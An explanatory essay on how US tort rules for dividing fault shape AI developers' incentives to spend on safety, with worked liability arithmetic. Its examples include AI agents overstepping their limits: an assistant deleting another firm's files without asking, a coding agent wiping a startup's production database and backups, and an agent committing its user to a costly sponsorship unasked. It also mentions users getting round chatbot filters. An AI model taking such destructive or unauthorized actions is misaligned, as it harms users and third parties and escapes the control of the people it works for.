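# How Rules for Dividing Fault Affect AI Developers' Spending on Safety

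## The parties to an AI accident and the rules that divide the blame

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people recover money from whoever wrongfully harmed them. It treats harm involving an AI system in much the same way as car crashes and botched surgery. Several people usually contribute to that kind of harm. One company trained the system, another sold it inside a product, someone gave it an instruction, and the person harmed may have been careless too. American courts divide the loss among them using a handful of rules, which differ from state to state and some of which date from the nineteenth century. These rules also affect how companies behave before an accident, since a company that expects to pay little for accidents has little financial reason to prevent them.

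### Four parties and one accident

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) invented an everyday accident for the mock-juror experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. The owner of an online electronics store manages a web server that he shares with his neighbor, who runs a restaurant. He keeps both businesses' files on it without labeling whose they are. The hosting company twice emails him to recommend its free backup feature, and he does nothing. The restaurant owner then gives the server password to an AI system and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the disk full, treats order and delivery data more than a week old as useless, and deletes it without asking. Most of the deleted files belong to the electronics store, which cannot process its outstanding orders and repair claims for months. The store owner loses $100,000.

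In the original story, one company both built the AI system and offered it to the public. Suppose instead, as is common, that one company trained the underlying model and another built a website-repair assistant on top of it. The accident then has four parties. The *developer*, which trained the model, could have trained it to ask before destroying anything. The *deployer*, which used the model in its own product, could have added a screen asking for the customer's consent before any deletion. The *user*, here the restaurant owner, could have mentioned that the server held someone else's files. The *victim*, the store owner, could have switched on the free backups. These precautions are all forms of *care*, which means any money or effort a party spends to make an accident less likely or less severe.

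A company's role depends on what it does, and one company can fill several roles. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027, a firm counts as a developer if it deliberately alters someone else's system in a way that brings that system under the law. Accidents can also involve further parties. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Anthropic had developed the model, the software company Cursor had deployed it in its coding tool, and PocketOS was the user. PocketOS was also a victim, as were the rental firms, whose staff could not match arriving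 customers with their bookings, as TechRound reported. The fifth party was Railway, the cloud host where the agent deleted the data using an access token with very broad permissions. Railway later helped to recover the data and patched its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*.

### What the victim has to prove

The usual claim is negligence, or harm through carelessness. The victim must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) covers how these elements apply to AI companies.

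The defendant must have owed the victim a *duty* of care. Modern courts treat this as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom contest it. The defendant must then have *breached* the duty, usually by taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have. The standard is the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert. A developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used safety technique, and following industry practice is not always a defense, because a whole industry may take less care than is reasonable. But nobody has to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

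The next element is causation, which has two parts. *Cause in fact* is the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the careless act. In the server accident, the deployer might argue that a consent screen would have changed nothing, because a restaurant owner with no technical skills would have clicked "yes". *Proximate cause* limits which consequences of a careless act a party is liable for, and it depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Nguyen and colleagues trained their mock jurors on the difference with a puzzle about a pensioner who loses $100,000 in benefits to an identity thief. Had he died before retirement, there would have been no benefits to steal, so staying alive passes the "but for" test, but it was not careless. He had also cheated his sister out of an inheritance, which was wrong but had nothing to do with the theft. Only his third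 act, posting his Social Security number online, was careless, necessary to the loss and foreseeably dangerous, so only that act counts as fault. The puzzle is about a victim's conduct, but courts judge victims by much the same tests as defendants.

Last, there must be *damage* of a kind that courts recognize, and the store owner's claim might fail here. Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic losses such as lost profits, reasoning that contracts should settle them, although a minority of courts are more willing to allow such claims. Suppose the court accepts the whole $100,000.

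The victim may also be able to claim that the product was defective, which concerns the product itself rather than how people behaved, as in a negligence claim. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, like a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode. The maker is *strictly liable* for it, meaning liable even if it took all reasonable care. A design defect lies in the blueprint itself, and most courts test for it by weighing the design's benefits against its risks. Courts judge a failure to warn by what warning would have been reasonable. Complaints about AI will mostly concern design or warnings, since copies of a model rarely depart from their blueprint, and a defect claim of either kind is close to a negligence claim. The store owner would say that an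 assistant that deletes files without asking is badly designed, and he could point to the obvious alternative of asking first.

American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a "product", a category they have traditionally separated from services, just as they have separated physical things from intangible ones. Sharkey wants courts to treat AI as a product because of the scale of the harm it can do. Choi is more doubtful about doing so for systems that staff keep updating behind the scenes. The European Union has settled the question through its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products released from December 9, 2026.

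### When the victim shares the fault

The jury decides who was at fault and divides 100 percent of the blame among those parties, who may include the victim. The judge then converts the percentages into dollars under the state's rules, starting with the victim's share.

Under *contributory negligence*, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. If the jury assigns 1% of the fault to the store owner for skipping the backups, he bears the whole $100,000 loss. *Comparative negligence* only reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, so at 1% he would recover $99,000. The pure form has no cutoff, so a victim who is 99% at fault can still collect $1,000. The modified forms add a cutoff at about half. Under a 50% bar, a victim with half the fault or more recovers nothing. Under a 51% bar, only a victim with more than half the fault recovers nothing. The table shows what the store owner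 could collect from all the defendants together.

| Victim's fault | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative | Modified, 50% bar | Modified, 51% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $0 | $99,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 51% | $0 | $49,000 | $0 | $0 |

In The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom said that people are at some point responsible for their own harm, but that any strict fault threshold for barring recovery is arbitrary. A victim 50.1% at fault recovers nothing, while one 49.9% at fault may recover a good deal.

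Most states have nevertheless chosen a cutoff. The law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer tracks the rules in *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart last updated in June 2026. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia keep contributory negligence, and the District has exempted pedestrians and cyclists since 2016. Ten states, including California, use pure comparative negligence. Ten have a 50% bar and 25 a 51% bar. In South Dakota, victims recover only if their negligence was slight. States have recently moved toward the cutoff. Florida gave up the pure form in 2023, Louisiana did so for accidents from January 2026 onward, and New York, otherwise a pure state, now has a bar for many car-injury suits. According to the chart, some states apply these schemes to negligence claims but not to product claims, a distinction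 that matters for AI.

### When several defendants share the fault

If the jury assigns 10% of the fault to the store owner, 20% to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 40% to the restaurant owner, the award is $90,000 under any of the comparative rules. A separate set of rules determines how much of that the developer might have to pay.

Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The developer owes $20,000, the deployer $30,000 and the restaurant owner $40,000. If the restaurant owner has no savings or insurance, the store owner collects only $50,000.

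Under *joint and several liability*, the victim may collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. The store owner can collect the entire $90,000 from the developer, even though the jury assigned the developer only a fifth of the fault. In most states the developer can then claim *contribution* from the others, meaning repayment of their shares, but a claim against a penniless restaurant owner is worth nothing. The choice between the two rules therefore determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a defendant with 1% of the fault may have to pay $99,000 because its co-defendant, with 98%, has no money.

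Under *modified joint and several liability*, a defendant can have to pay the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 51%, none of the defendants in the example reaches it, so each pays only its own share. If the developer's share were 50% and the store owner's still 10%, the developer would owe $50,000. At 51%, it could have to pay up to $90,000. Thresholds vary, and Pennsylvania's is 60%.

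Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, 29 with a modified form and 14 with pure several liability. The four states that keep contributory negligence are all among the seven. In Maryland, one of the four, a store owner who was not at fault could therefore collect all his damages from a developer with a small share of the fault, but a store owner who was slightly at fault himself could collect nothing from anyone.

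### Why the AI system has no share

The AI system deleted the files, but none of these percentages goes to it, because a share of fault is a share of a debt, and only a legal person (a human being or an organization such as a corporation) can owe a debt. Nobody can sue an AI system, and it has no money to compensate a victim. If a court in a state with several liability gave it 40% anyway, the victim would go without $40,000 of compensation. Jurors may still want to blame the AI system, as about a third of the participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did at first, but in a real case those points have to go to someone else.

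Idaho, North Dakota and Utah wrote the principle into law between 2022 and 2024 by denying AI systems legal personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Tennessee as a fourth state. One motive is accountability. Maynard, an Oklahoma legislator who proposed a bill to prohibit AI personhood, wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*).

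A company might argue, more subtly, that the system acted so unpredictably that it broke the chain of causation. Choi finds this unpersuasive, because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is likely to remain responsible for the general kind of harm that follows. California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, rules out the argument by barring a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity," so a developer can try to blame the deployer, the user or the victim.

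Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways a court could hold the deployer responsible for all of the system's conduct. It could treat the system like an employee, whose share of fault the law adds to the employer's, or like a defective product. If a court does neither, the jury must judge how careful each person and company was and divide the fault accordingly.

### From the payment to the precaution

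Before an accident, a developer can pay to train its model to ask before deleting files. That training costs the same wherever the accident later happens, but what the developer would owe depends on the state's rule. With the percentages above, it would owe $20,000 under several liability, as much as $90,000 under joint and several liability if the others cannot pay, and nothing in a state with contributory negligence, because the store owner was 10% at fault. Sharkey gives the usual rationale for making producers pay, which is that it should induce them to take the precautions that are worth their cost in harm avoided. A producer that weighs the cost of care against what it expects to pay will do that only if the payment reflects the harm, and each of these rules changes the payment. Which of them give a developer reason to buy as much safety as its system needs, and which let it buy less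 because someone else will bear the loss?

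## How much safety each party should buy

Economists who study tort law usually define the right amount of safety as the amount that leaves everyone together best off, after subtracting the losses from accidents and the effort of preventing them. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, built the first formal model of accident law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, extended the analysis from how carefully people do risky things to how often they do them, and set aside the separate question of who deserves to pay. Landes and Posner (1987), in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law*, proposed that tort law as a whole works as a system for putting the efficient amount of resources into safety.

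### The lowest total cost

In a hypothetical example, a company that hosts databases for other businesses builds an AI agent on a developer's model to maintain its customers' databases. The company is the deployer, and its customers, taken together, are the victim. The deployer runs the agent itself, so for now there is no separate user. The agent could destroy data worth $100 million. If nobody takes any precautions, the chance of this in a given year is 4%, so the expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $4.0 million a year.

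Each party has one precaution available. For $1.0 million a year, the developer can train the model to ask before it destroys anything, which lowers the probability by 2 percentage points. For $0.4 million, the deployer can add a confirmation screen, which takes off 1 point. For $0.1 million, the customers can withdraw access rights that the agent does not need, which takes off half a point. The quantity to minimize is the social cost:

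social cost = x + y + z + p(x, y, z) × h

Here x, y and z are what the developer, the deployer and the victim spend on care, h is the harm, and p(x, y, z) is the probability of an accident given that spending. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the same formula for one injurer and one victim. Three yes-or-no precautions give eight possible combinations.

| Who takes care | Spending on care | Yearly probability | Expected harm | Social cost |
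|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 4.0% | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Victim | $0.1m | 3.5% | $3.5m | $3.6m |
| Deployer | $0.4m | 3.0% | $3.0m | $3.4m |
| Developer | $1.0m | 2.0% | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Deployer and victim | $0.5m | 2.5% | $2.5m | $3.0m |
| Developer and victim | $1.1m | 1.5% | $1.5m | $2.6m |
| Developer and deployer | $1.4m | 1.0% | $1.0m | $2.4m |
| All three | $1.5m | 0.5% | $0.5m | $2.0m |

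All three parties should act, because together they cut the social cost from $4.0 million to $2.0 million, and the total would be higher if any one of them did nothing. The accident would still happen about once in two hundred years on average, but that may be the right amount of risk to leave. If the developer could spend another $1.0 million on training to cut the probability by a further 0.3 percentage points, that would save only $0.3 million in expected harm, so the money would be better spent elsewhere.

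In most versions of the model, parties can spend any amount on care, and each should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. For the developer, the condition is −(∂p/∂x) × h = 1, where ∂p/∂x is the change in the probability of harm per extra dollar of its care. The deployer and the victim each have a condition of the same form. Feldman and Frost (1998) argue in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* that yes-or-no choices are often closer to real lawsuits. A defective-truck case, for example, may be about whether the fuel tank belonged inside or outside the frame. Whether an AI agent asks before deleting is also a yes-or-no choice.

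### The Hand formula

A judge expressed much the same idea in a legal opinion decades before Brown's model. In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster readjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge in New York Harbor. The barge broke loose, struck a tanker whose propeller punctured its hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody noticed the leak.

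In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit introduced a now-famous negligence formula to decide whether the victim, the owner of a sunken barge, had been careless in leaving it unattended. Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the injury (L). The burden need not be money. Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He nevertheless found the owner at fault because the bargee, the barge's attendant, was absent during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking, and the two companies whose employees had handled the lines each bore a third.

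Economists have since adjusted Hand's formula. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey for the *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*, note that Hand did not make clear whether he meant total or marginal amounts, and they assume he meant marginal ones. The difference can decide a case. Suppose the developer's training cost $3.0 million instead of $1.0 million. A court that read the formula literally would compare that with the whole expected harm of $4.0 million and find the developer negligent for skipping the training. But the training prevents only $2.0 million of harm, so buying it would be a waste. On the marginal reading, with the original costs, the developer fails the test if it skips the training, which costs $1.0 million and prevents $2.0 million of harm. A deployer also fails without a confirmation screen ($0.4 million against $1.0 million), as do customers who leave the access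 rights alone ($0.1 million against $0.5 million).

The problem is harder when one party's precaution makes another's less useful. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) gives an example with a loss of $1,000 and a probability of 10%. The injurer can prevent the accident entirely for $60, and the victim can halve the probability for $40. The cheapest outcome is for the injurer to spend $60 and the victim nothing. Suppose the victim has spent the $40 anyway. The remaining expected loss is $50, so a court that considers what the victim actually did would excuse the injurer for not spending $60. A court that assumes the victim efficiently spent nothing would find the injurer negligent. Economists have usually followed Brown in using the second method. The choice of method makes no difference in the database example, because each precaution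 removes the same number of points whatever the others do. It could matter a good deal with real systems, since a confirmation screen adds little when the model already asks for confirmation.

Few courts do this arithmetic openly. They usually apply the reasonable-person standard, which Schäfer and Schönenberger call vague and flexible. But a victim's lawyer can approximate the formula by naming one extra precaution and showing what it would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented.

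### A developer under three rules

Now suppose the deployer and the customers take their precautions, so the developer's decision alone determines whether the yearly probability is 0.5% or 2.5%. The table shows how much the developer expects to pay in a year for training and damages together.

| Rule | Developer trains the model | Developer skips the training |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1.0m | $0 |
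| Strict liability | $1.5m | $2.5m |
| Negligence | $1.0m | $2.5m |

With no liability, the developer keeps its $1.0 million and the customers lose another $2.0 million a year.

Under strict liability, the developer bears the cost of the care it takes and all the expected harm, so anything that lowers the social cost also lowers the developer's cost. The developer trains the model because $1.5 million is less than $2.5 million.

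Under negligence, a developer that takes due care owes nothing, even if the accident happens. A developer that falls short is the only careless party and faces the full $2.5 million a year, so developers spend the $1.0 million on due care. Brown proved that strict liability and negligence both lead an injurer to take efficient care, provided the court sets due care at the efficient level. The $0.5 million of harm that remains when everyone is careful falls on the developer under strict liability and on the customers under negligence.

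The "but for" test excuses a careless developer from liability for accidents that the training would not have prevented. If a court could identify those accidents perfectly, the developer's expected damages would fall from $2.5 million to $2.0 million, still twice the cost of the training. Schäfer and Schönenberger write that German law limits liability in a similar way.

Strict liability also requires less of courts than negligence does. Under strict liability, Shavell observes, a court needs to know only how large the harm was. Under negligence it must also work out the efficient level of care and find out how much care the defendant took. For an AI model, that means working out what a different training program would have cost and how many deletions it would have prevented. The negligence standard cannot cover conduct that courts cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver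 checks the rear-view mirror, and a developer's counterpart might be how closely its engineers read the test results before a launch. A strictly liable developer has reason to have them read closely even if nobody could prove that they had not been.

Courts' mistakes about due care have lopsided effects. If a court requires no special training, the developer provides none. If a court requires too much, the developer will often comply anyway. Suppose the court requires a training program that costs $1.4 million and is hardly safer than the $1.0 million one. A developer that chose the cheaper program would be negligent and would owe the remaining expected harm of $0.5 million, for a total of $1.5 million, so it buys the wasteful program. If the required program cost more than $1.5 million, the developer would instead buy the efficient $1.0 million program and pay for the harm. *Efficiency,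 Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*, points out that errors can distort care substantially even if courts err equally in both directions.

Because design and warning claims resemble negligence claims, American developers mostly face something close to the negligence rule, though *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that true strict liability remains viable for AI. Outside product law, courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting, as Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. An AI agent that thousands of businesses use every day would probably be too common to qualify, however dangerous it was.

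### How widely to release the system

Care is how safely a party does something, and *activity level* is how much of it the party does. For a developer, activity level is mainly how widely it releases a system. Shavell's 1980 article showed that negligence controls care but leaves activity too high. Drivers who obey every rule still hit some pedestrians, but they owe nothing for those accidents and so have no reason to consider them when deciding whether to take a trip. Strictly liable drivers would pay for the accidents and would skip the less valuable trips.

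Suppose a second hosting company, with similar customers and similar risks, wants to license the agent. After paying for precautions, the parties would gain $0.4 million a year from the deal, but it would still cause $0.5 million a year in expected harm. The deal should not go ahead, because the harm exceeds the gain by $0.1 million a year. Under negligence, a careful developer isn't liable for that harm, so it signs. Under strict liability, the developer has to add $0.5 million a year to its price, and the parties don't make the deal because that is more than they would gain.

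That result assumes that customers overlook the risk. Shavell distinguished victims who are strangers to the injurer from victims who are its customers. Customers who know they will bear $0.5 million of expected harm treat it as part of the price and refuse the deal, even under negligence. If they underestimate the danger, they buy too much. The electronics store owner in the server accident had bought nothing from the AI company, so he could not respond to the risk by buying less. When victims are strangers like him, negligence gives sellers no reason to consider the remaining harm.

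In Shavell's model, the cost of a driver's care recurs with every trip, whereas an AI developer pays to train a model once and can then license it many times. The extra $1.0 million of training was not worth buying when it saved only $0.3 million, but it would save $1.2 million across four similar deployments. Due care should therefore be higher for a widely released model than for the same model used in a single product.

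In practice, the line between care and activity depends on what courts examine. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) notes that scholars also use "activity level" as a catchall for any precaution that a court ignores in judging negligence. By that definition, activity level could include the decision to let an agent work on live databases instead of having it draft commands for a person to run. The *South Carolina Law Review* article makes the related criticism that the Hand formula does too little to discourage riskier ways of doing something when the injurer has taken every cost-effective precaution.

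Strict liability has its own problem with activity levels, because customers who expect full compensation have no reason to limit their exposure, for instance by giving the agent fewer databases to manage. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss and damages only move the loss from one to the other. He later noted that a fine would work, with the injurer paying the state for the harm and the victim going uncompensated, but few legislatures would want to defend that to victims. Of the two ordinary rules, strict liability is better when the injurer's activity matters more, and negligence is better when the victim's does.

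Li, Faure and Havu (2022) apply this reasoning to AI in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*. They favor strict liability for developers, who know most about a system's risks and usually have the assets to pay. For most companies that operate AI systems, they prefer fault-based liability, with strict liability only for extremely dangerous uses. They would also limit a developer's strict liability to risks it could have predicted given the state of the art, since liability for unforeseeable harm does little to improve safety and may suppress useful products. This limit is sensible if the developer's ignorance is genuine, but it gives developers less reason to look for new risks.

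### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of accidents, proposed a principle that looks much simpler. The loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. The idea is popular in debates about AI. Li and colleagues report that an expert group set up by the European Commission endorsed a version of it in 2019. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus among scholars, with a range of caveats, that AI developers are the cheapest avoiders, rather than users or operators. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports the same finding from several economic analyses and adds that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

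The principle works well when one precaution is enough. In Feldman and Frost's example, an accident has an expected cost of $100, and the defendant can prevent it for $30 or the plaintiff for $25, so only the plaintiff should act. The Hand formula can go wrong if a court applies it to the defendant alone, because $30 is less than $100. The defendant then spends the $30, the plaintiff relies on that and does nothing, and society pays $5 more than necessary. Landes and Posner call such cases "alternative care", as opposed to "joint care", where the best outcome requires precautions by more than one party.

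The database accident is a case of joint care, and it is not clear who the cheapest avoider is. The customers can reduce the probability of the accident at the lowest cost, $0.2 million per point, against $0.4 million for the deployer and $0.5 million for the developer. But the developer's precaution produces the largest net saving, $1.0 million. The social cost is $3.6 million if only the customers act and $3.0 million if only the developer acts, compared with $2.0 million if all three act. Shavell traces the flaw in the cheapest-avoider principle to its assumption that either party could prevent the accident alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that when an AI system has many suppliers, a rule that leaves any of them without exposure encourages that party to invest too little.

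Greater autonomy can change how much each party should spend. If people learn to click "yes" without reading, or the agent works too fast for anyone to follow, the confirmation screen may remove only 0.3 points instead of 1. It would then prevent $0.3 million of harm for $0.4 million, and the deployer should stop paying for it. The developer would have to provide more of the safety, as the scholars who call developers the cheapest avoiders expect. But that conclusion depends on how well each precaution works in a particular product, and the customers' $0.1 million would still be worth spending.

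Calabresi's idea is more useful for deciding who should bear the $0.5 million that remains once everyone has been careful. Carbonara and colleagues split that idea into several questions, including who creates the most risk, who can cut back the activity at the lowest cost and who can best bear a loss. A developer that controls its model's release is a strong candidate for the party that can cut back at the lowest cost, and its insurer may be best able to bear the loss.

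### What the model takes for granted

These results depend on assumptions that often fail in real accidents. One is that a careless developer pays for the whole harm. Under negligence, the developer in the example trains its model only if it expects to pay more than 40% of the harm, because the training costs $1.0 million, which is 40% of the $2.5 million in harm expected each year without it. Under strict liability the threshold is 50%, because the developer also pays for accidents that happen after the training, and the training therefore saves it only a share of $2.0 million. If a court refused to compensate the customers' lost profits and awarded only $35 million, a careless developer would expect to pay $0.875 million a year, less than the training costs, and would save money by skipping the training. The payment also shrinks if other parties share the fault, the victim's own carelessness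 reduces the award, or the developer runs out of assets.

Another assumption is that courts measure care and harm correctly, including each party's share of fault. A third is that everyone knows the risks. A developer can weigh $1.0 million of training against 2 points of probability only if it can roughly estimate both, and for a new kind of agent it may have to guess. A developer that underestimates the danger will buy too little care even if it has to pay for every accident. Shavell also assumes that the parties are risk neutral, meaning they treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to losing $1 million for certain. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 million would not treat the two as equivalent.

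Finally, the model assumes that a careless developer is liable if better training would have prevented the accident. Shavell says in a footnote to his 1980 article that he ignores "causal or other reasons for limiting the scope of liability". In court, a developer's lawyers are likely to raise such reasons before anyone discusses the cost of training, arguing that the deployer's decisions or a user's misuse of the agent relieved the developer of all responsibility.

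## Whether the developer is in the case at all: proximate cause and misuse by others

A careless developer can still owe nothing, because the victim has to show that the carelessness caused the loss. The claim fails if the accident would have happened anyway or if the harm was too remote from the careless act. It can also fail if someone else, often a criminal or a reckless user, did something afterwards that a judge regards as the real cause. A jury dividing the fault might assign the developer 10% or 40%, but a judge who finds no causation ends the case against it, often before any jury has heard what safer training would have cost.

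### Accidents that better training would not have prevented

In the database example, the developer's training cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 2.5% to 0.5%, so it would prevent four of every five accidents that happen without it. Under the "but for" test, the developer owes nothing for the fifth, because that accident would have happened even with the training.

Early economic models made a careless injurer pay for every accident, even those that care would not have prevented. The legal scholar Marcel Kahan objected to this in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care Under the Negligence Rule* (1989). Without the fifth accident, the developer's expected damages are $2.0 million a year, which equals the harm its carelessness adds and is still enough to make it buy the training. The narrower liability also removes the pressure to buy the wasteful $1.4 million program when a court wrongly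 requires it. The developer can safely keep the $1.0 million program because it would owe damages only for accidents that the more expensive one would have prevented, and there are hardly any.

Courts can seldom tell which accidents would have happened without the developer's carelessness. A victim must show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the accident, and if nothing distinguishes the fifth accident from the other four, the probability is 80% in every case. The developer then pays for all five, or $2.5 million a year. The same standard can excuse the developer completely. Suppose a monitoring tool costing $0.1 million a year would remove 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points of risk that remain after training. The tool is worth buying because it prevents $0.2 million of expected harm a year. But it would stop only two in five of the remaining accidents, so no victim could show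 that the tool would probably have prevented theirs, and a developer that went without it would never pay damages.

Better records, such as a log of an AI agent's instructions and actions, would help. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts treat this log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from what its user authorized. A log might show that the agent did exactly what the monitoring tool was built to catch, giving the victim proof instead of 40% odds. But many victims will not get as far as seeking a log. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved.

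### Foreseeable harm and the scope of the risk

Some losses pass the "but for" test and still seem too remote to charge to the defendant. Many courts ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred. The American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* summarize American common law and influence judges, now prefers to ask whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. He does not owe her damages for the toe, because handing her the gun was careless only in that she might have shot someone, not because it was heavy.

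The two tests usually give the same answer. Skipping the training is careless because the model might destroy data, so the lost records and the cost of rebuilding them are within the risk. If an engineer drives in at midnight to restore the database and crashes on the way, the developer's carelessness is a "but for" cause of her injuries, though a court would probably not make the developer pay for them.

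Whether a harm caused by AI counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Yao recounts how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay that, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. No engineer could have predicted that particular deal, but anyone who has worked with agents could have predicted that one of them would someday commit its user to something he had not agreed to.

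Some scholars therefore want courts to ask only whether this general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test would establish that developers owe a duty of care, but objects that it would not help divide fault between the developer and the user. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) are more worried, arguing in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's autonomy can shield the developer, the deployer and the user alike, because it obscures what any of them foresaw or intended. California bans the defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but defendants there can still dispute foreseeability.

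Courts give developers better incentives when they ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable. Developers pay for training meant to prevent a whole class of failures, not one particular accident, and almost every accident is unusual in its details. If courts asked whether the developer could have foreseen that a particular agent would delete particular files in a particular way, the answer would nearly always be no. The foreseeability test is flexible enough to allow either approach. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair.

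### Crimes, evaded safeguards and suicide

When someone else's act comes between the developer's carelessness and the harm, a court has to decide whether that act is a superseding cause, which would end the developer's responsibility. Judges once tended to treat any deliberate crime as a superseding cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to release the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. The case for holding the defendant responsible is strongest when the crime is the one the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar.

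Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a developer in the landlord's position that releases a powerful model without testing it for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to write a computer worm he could not have written otherwise. The developer would find it hard to call this unforeseeable, because AI experts have warned of such misuse for years and many AI companies acknowledge the danger. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or too hard to administer. States differ on this, so a developer might face a trial in one state and win a dismissal in another.

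A court can also exclude only part of a claim. In litigation by school districts against Meta and other social media companies, the US District Court for the Northern District of California generally let the claims proceed but excluded certain allegations because they depended on the unforeseeable conduct of third parties (*MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*).

A user who evades a safeguard raises a similar question. In product cases, courts commonly ask whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse, and a warning or prohibition does not always settle the matter. Chatbot users predictably try to talk their way past a refusal, just as factory workers remove a guard that slows down their machine. If courts released the developer from liability whenever a user got around a filter, developers with the weakest filters would escape liability most often. If courts never did so,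 developers would be liable for harm caused by determined experts whom no affordable filter could stop. The sensible test, as under the Hand formula, is whether a stronger filter would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that supersedes the carelessness of others, with two main exceptions. One applies when the defendant's conduct brought on a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse. The other applies when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital or a jail does. A chatbot company does not fit the second exception easily, although a product that people confide in every night comes much closer to it than an ordinary household appliance does. If courts applied the traditional rule to chatbots without exceptions, liability would give their makers no reason to build safeguards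 for suicidal users, even cheap and effective ones.

### What a chance of release does to the safety budget

Suppose judges release the developer in a fraction *q* of the accidents it would otherwise have to pay for. Under the negligence rule, a developer that skips the $1.0 million training then expects to pay (1 − *q*) × $2.5 million, so training is cheaper only if *q* is below 60%. If courts also excuse the developer from accidents that training would not have prevented, it expects to pay (1 − *q*) × $2.0 million, and training is cheaper only if *q* is below 50%.

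| Chance of release (*q*) | Careless developer pays, all accidents | Careless developer pays, preventable accidents only | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.50m | $2.00m | $1.00m |
| 25% | $1.88m | $1.50m | $1.00m |
| 50% | $1.25m | $1.00m | $1.00m |
| 60% | $1.00m | $0.80m | $1.00m |
| 75% | $0.63m | $0.50m | $1.00m |

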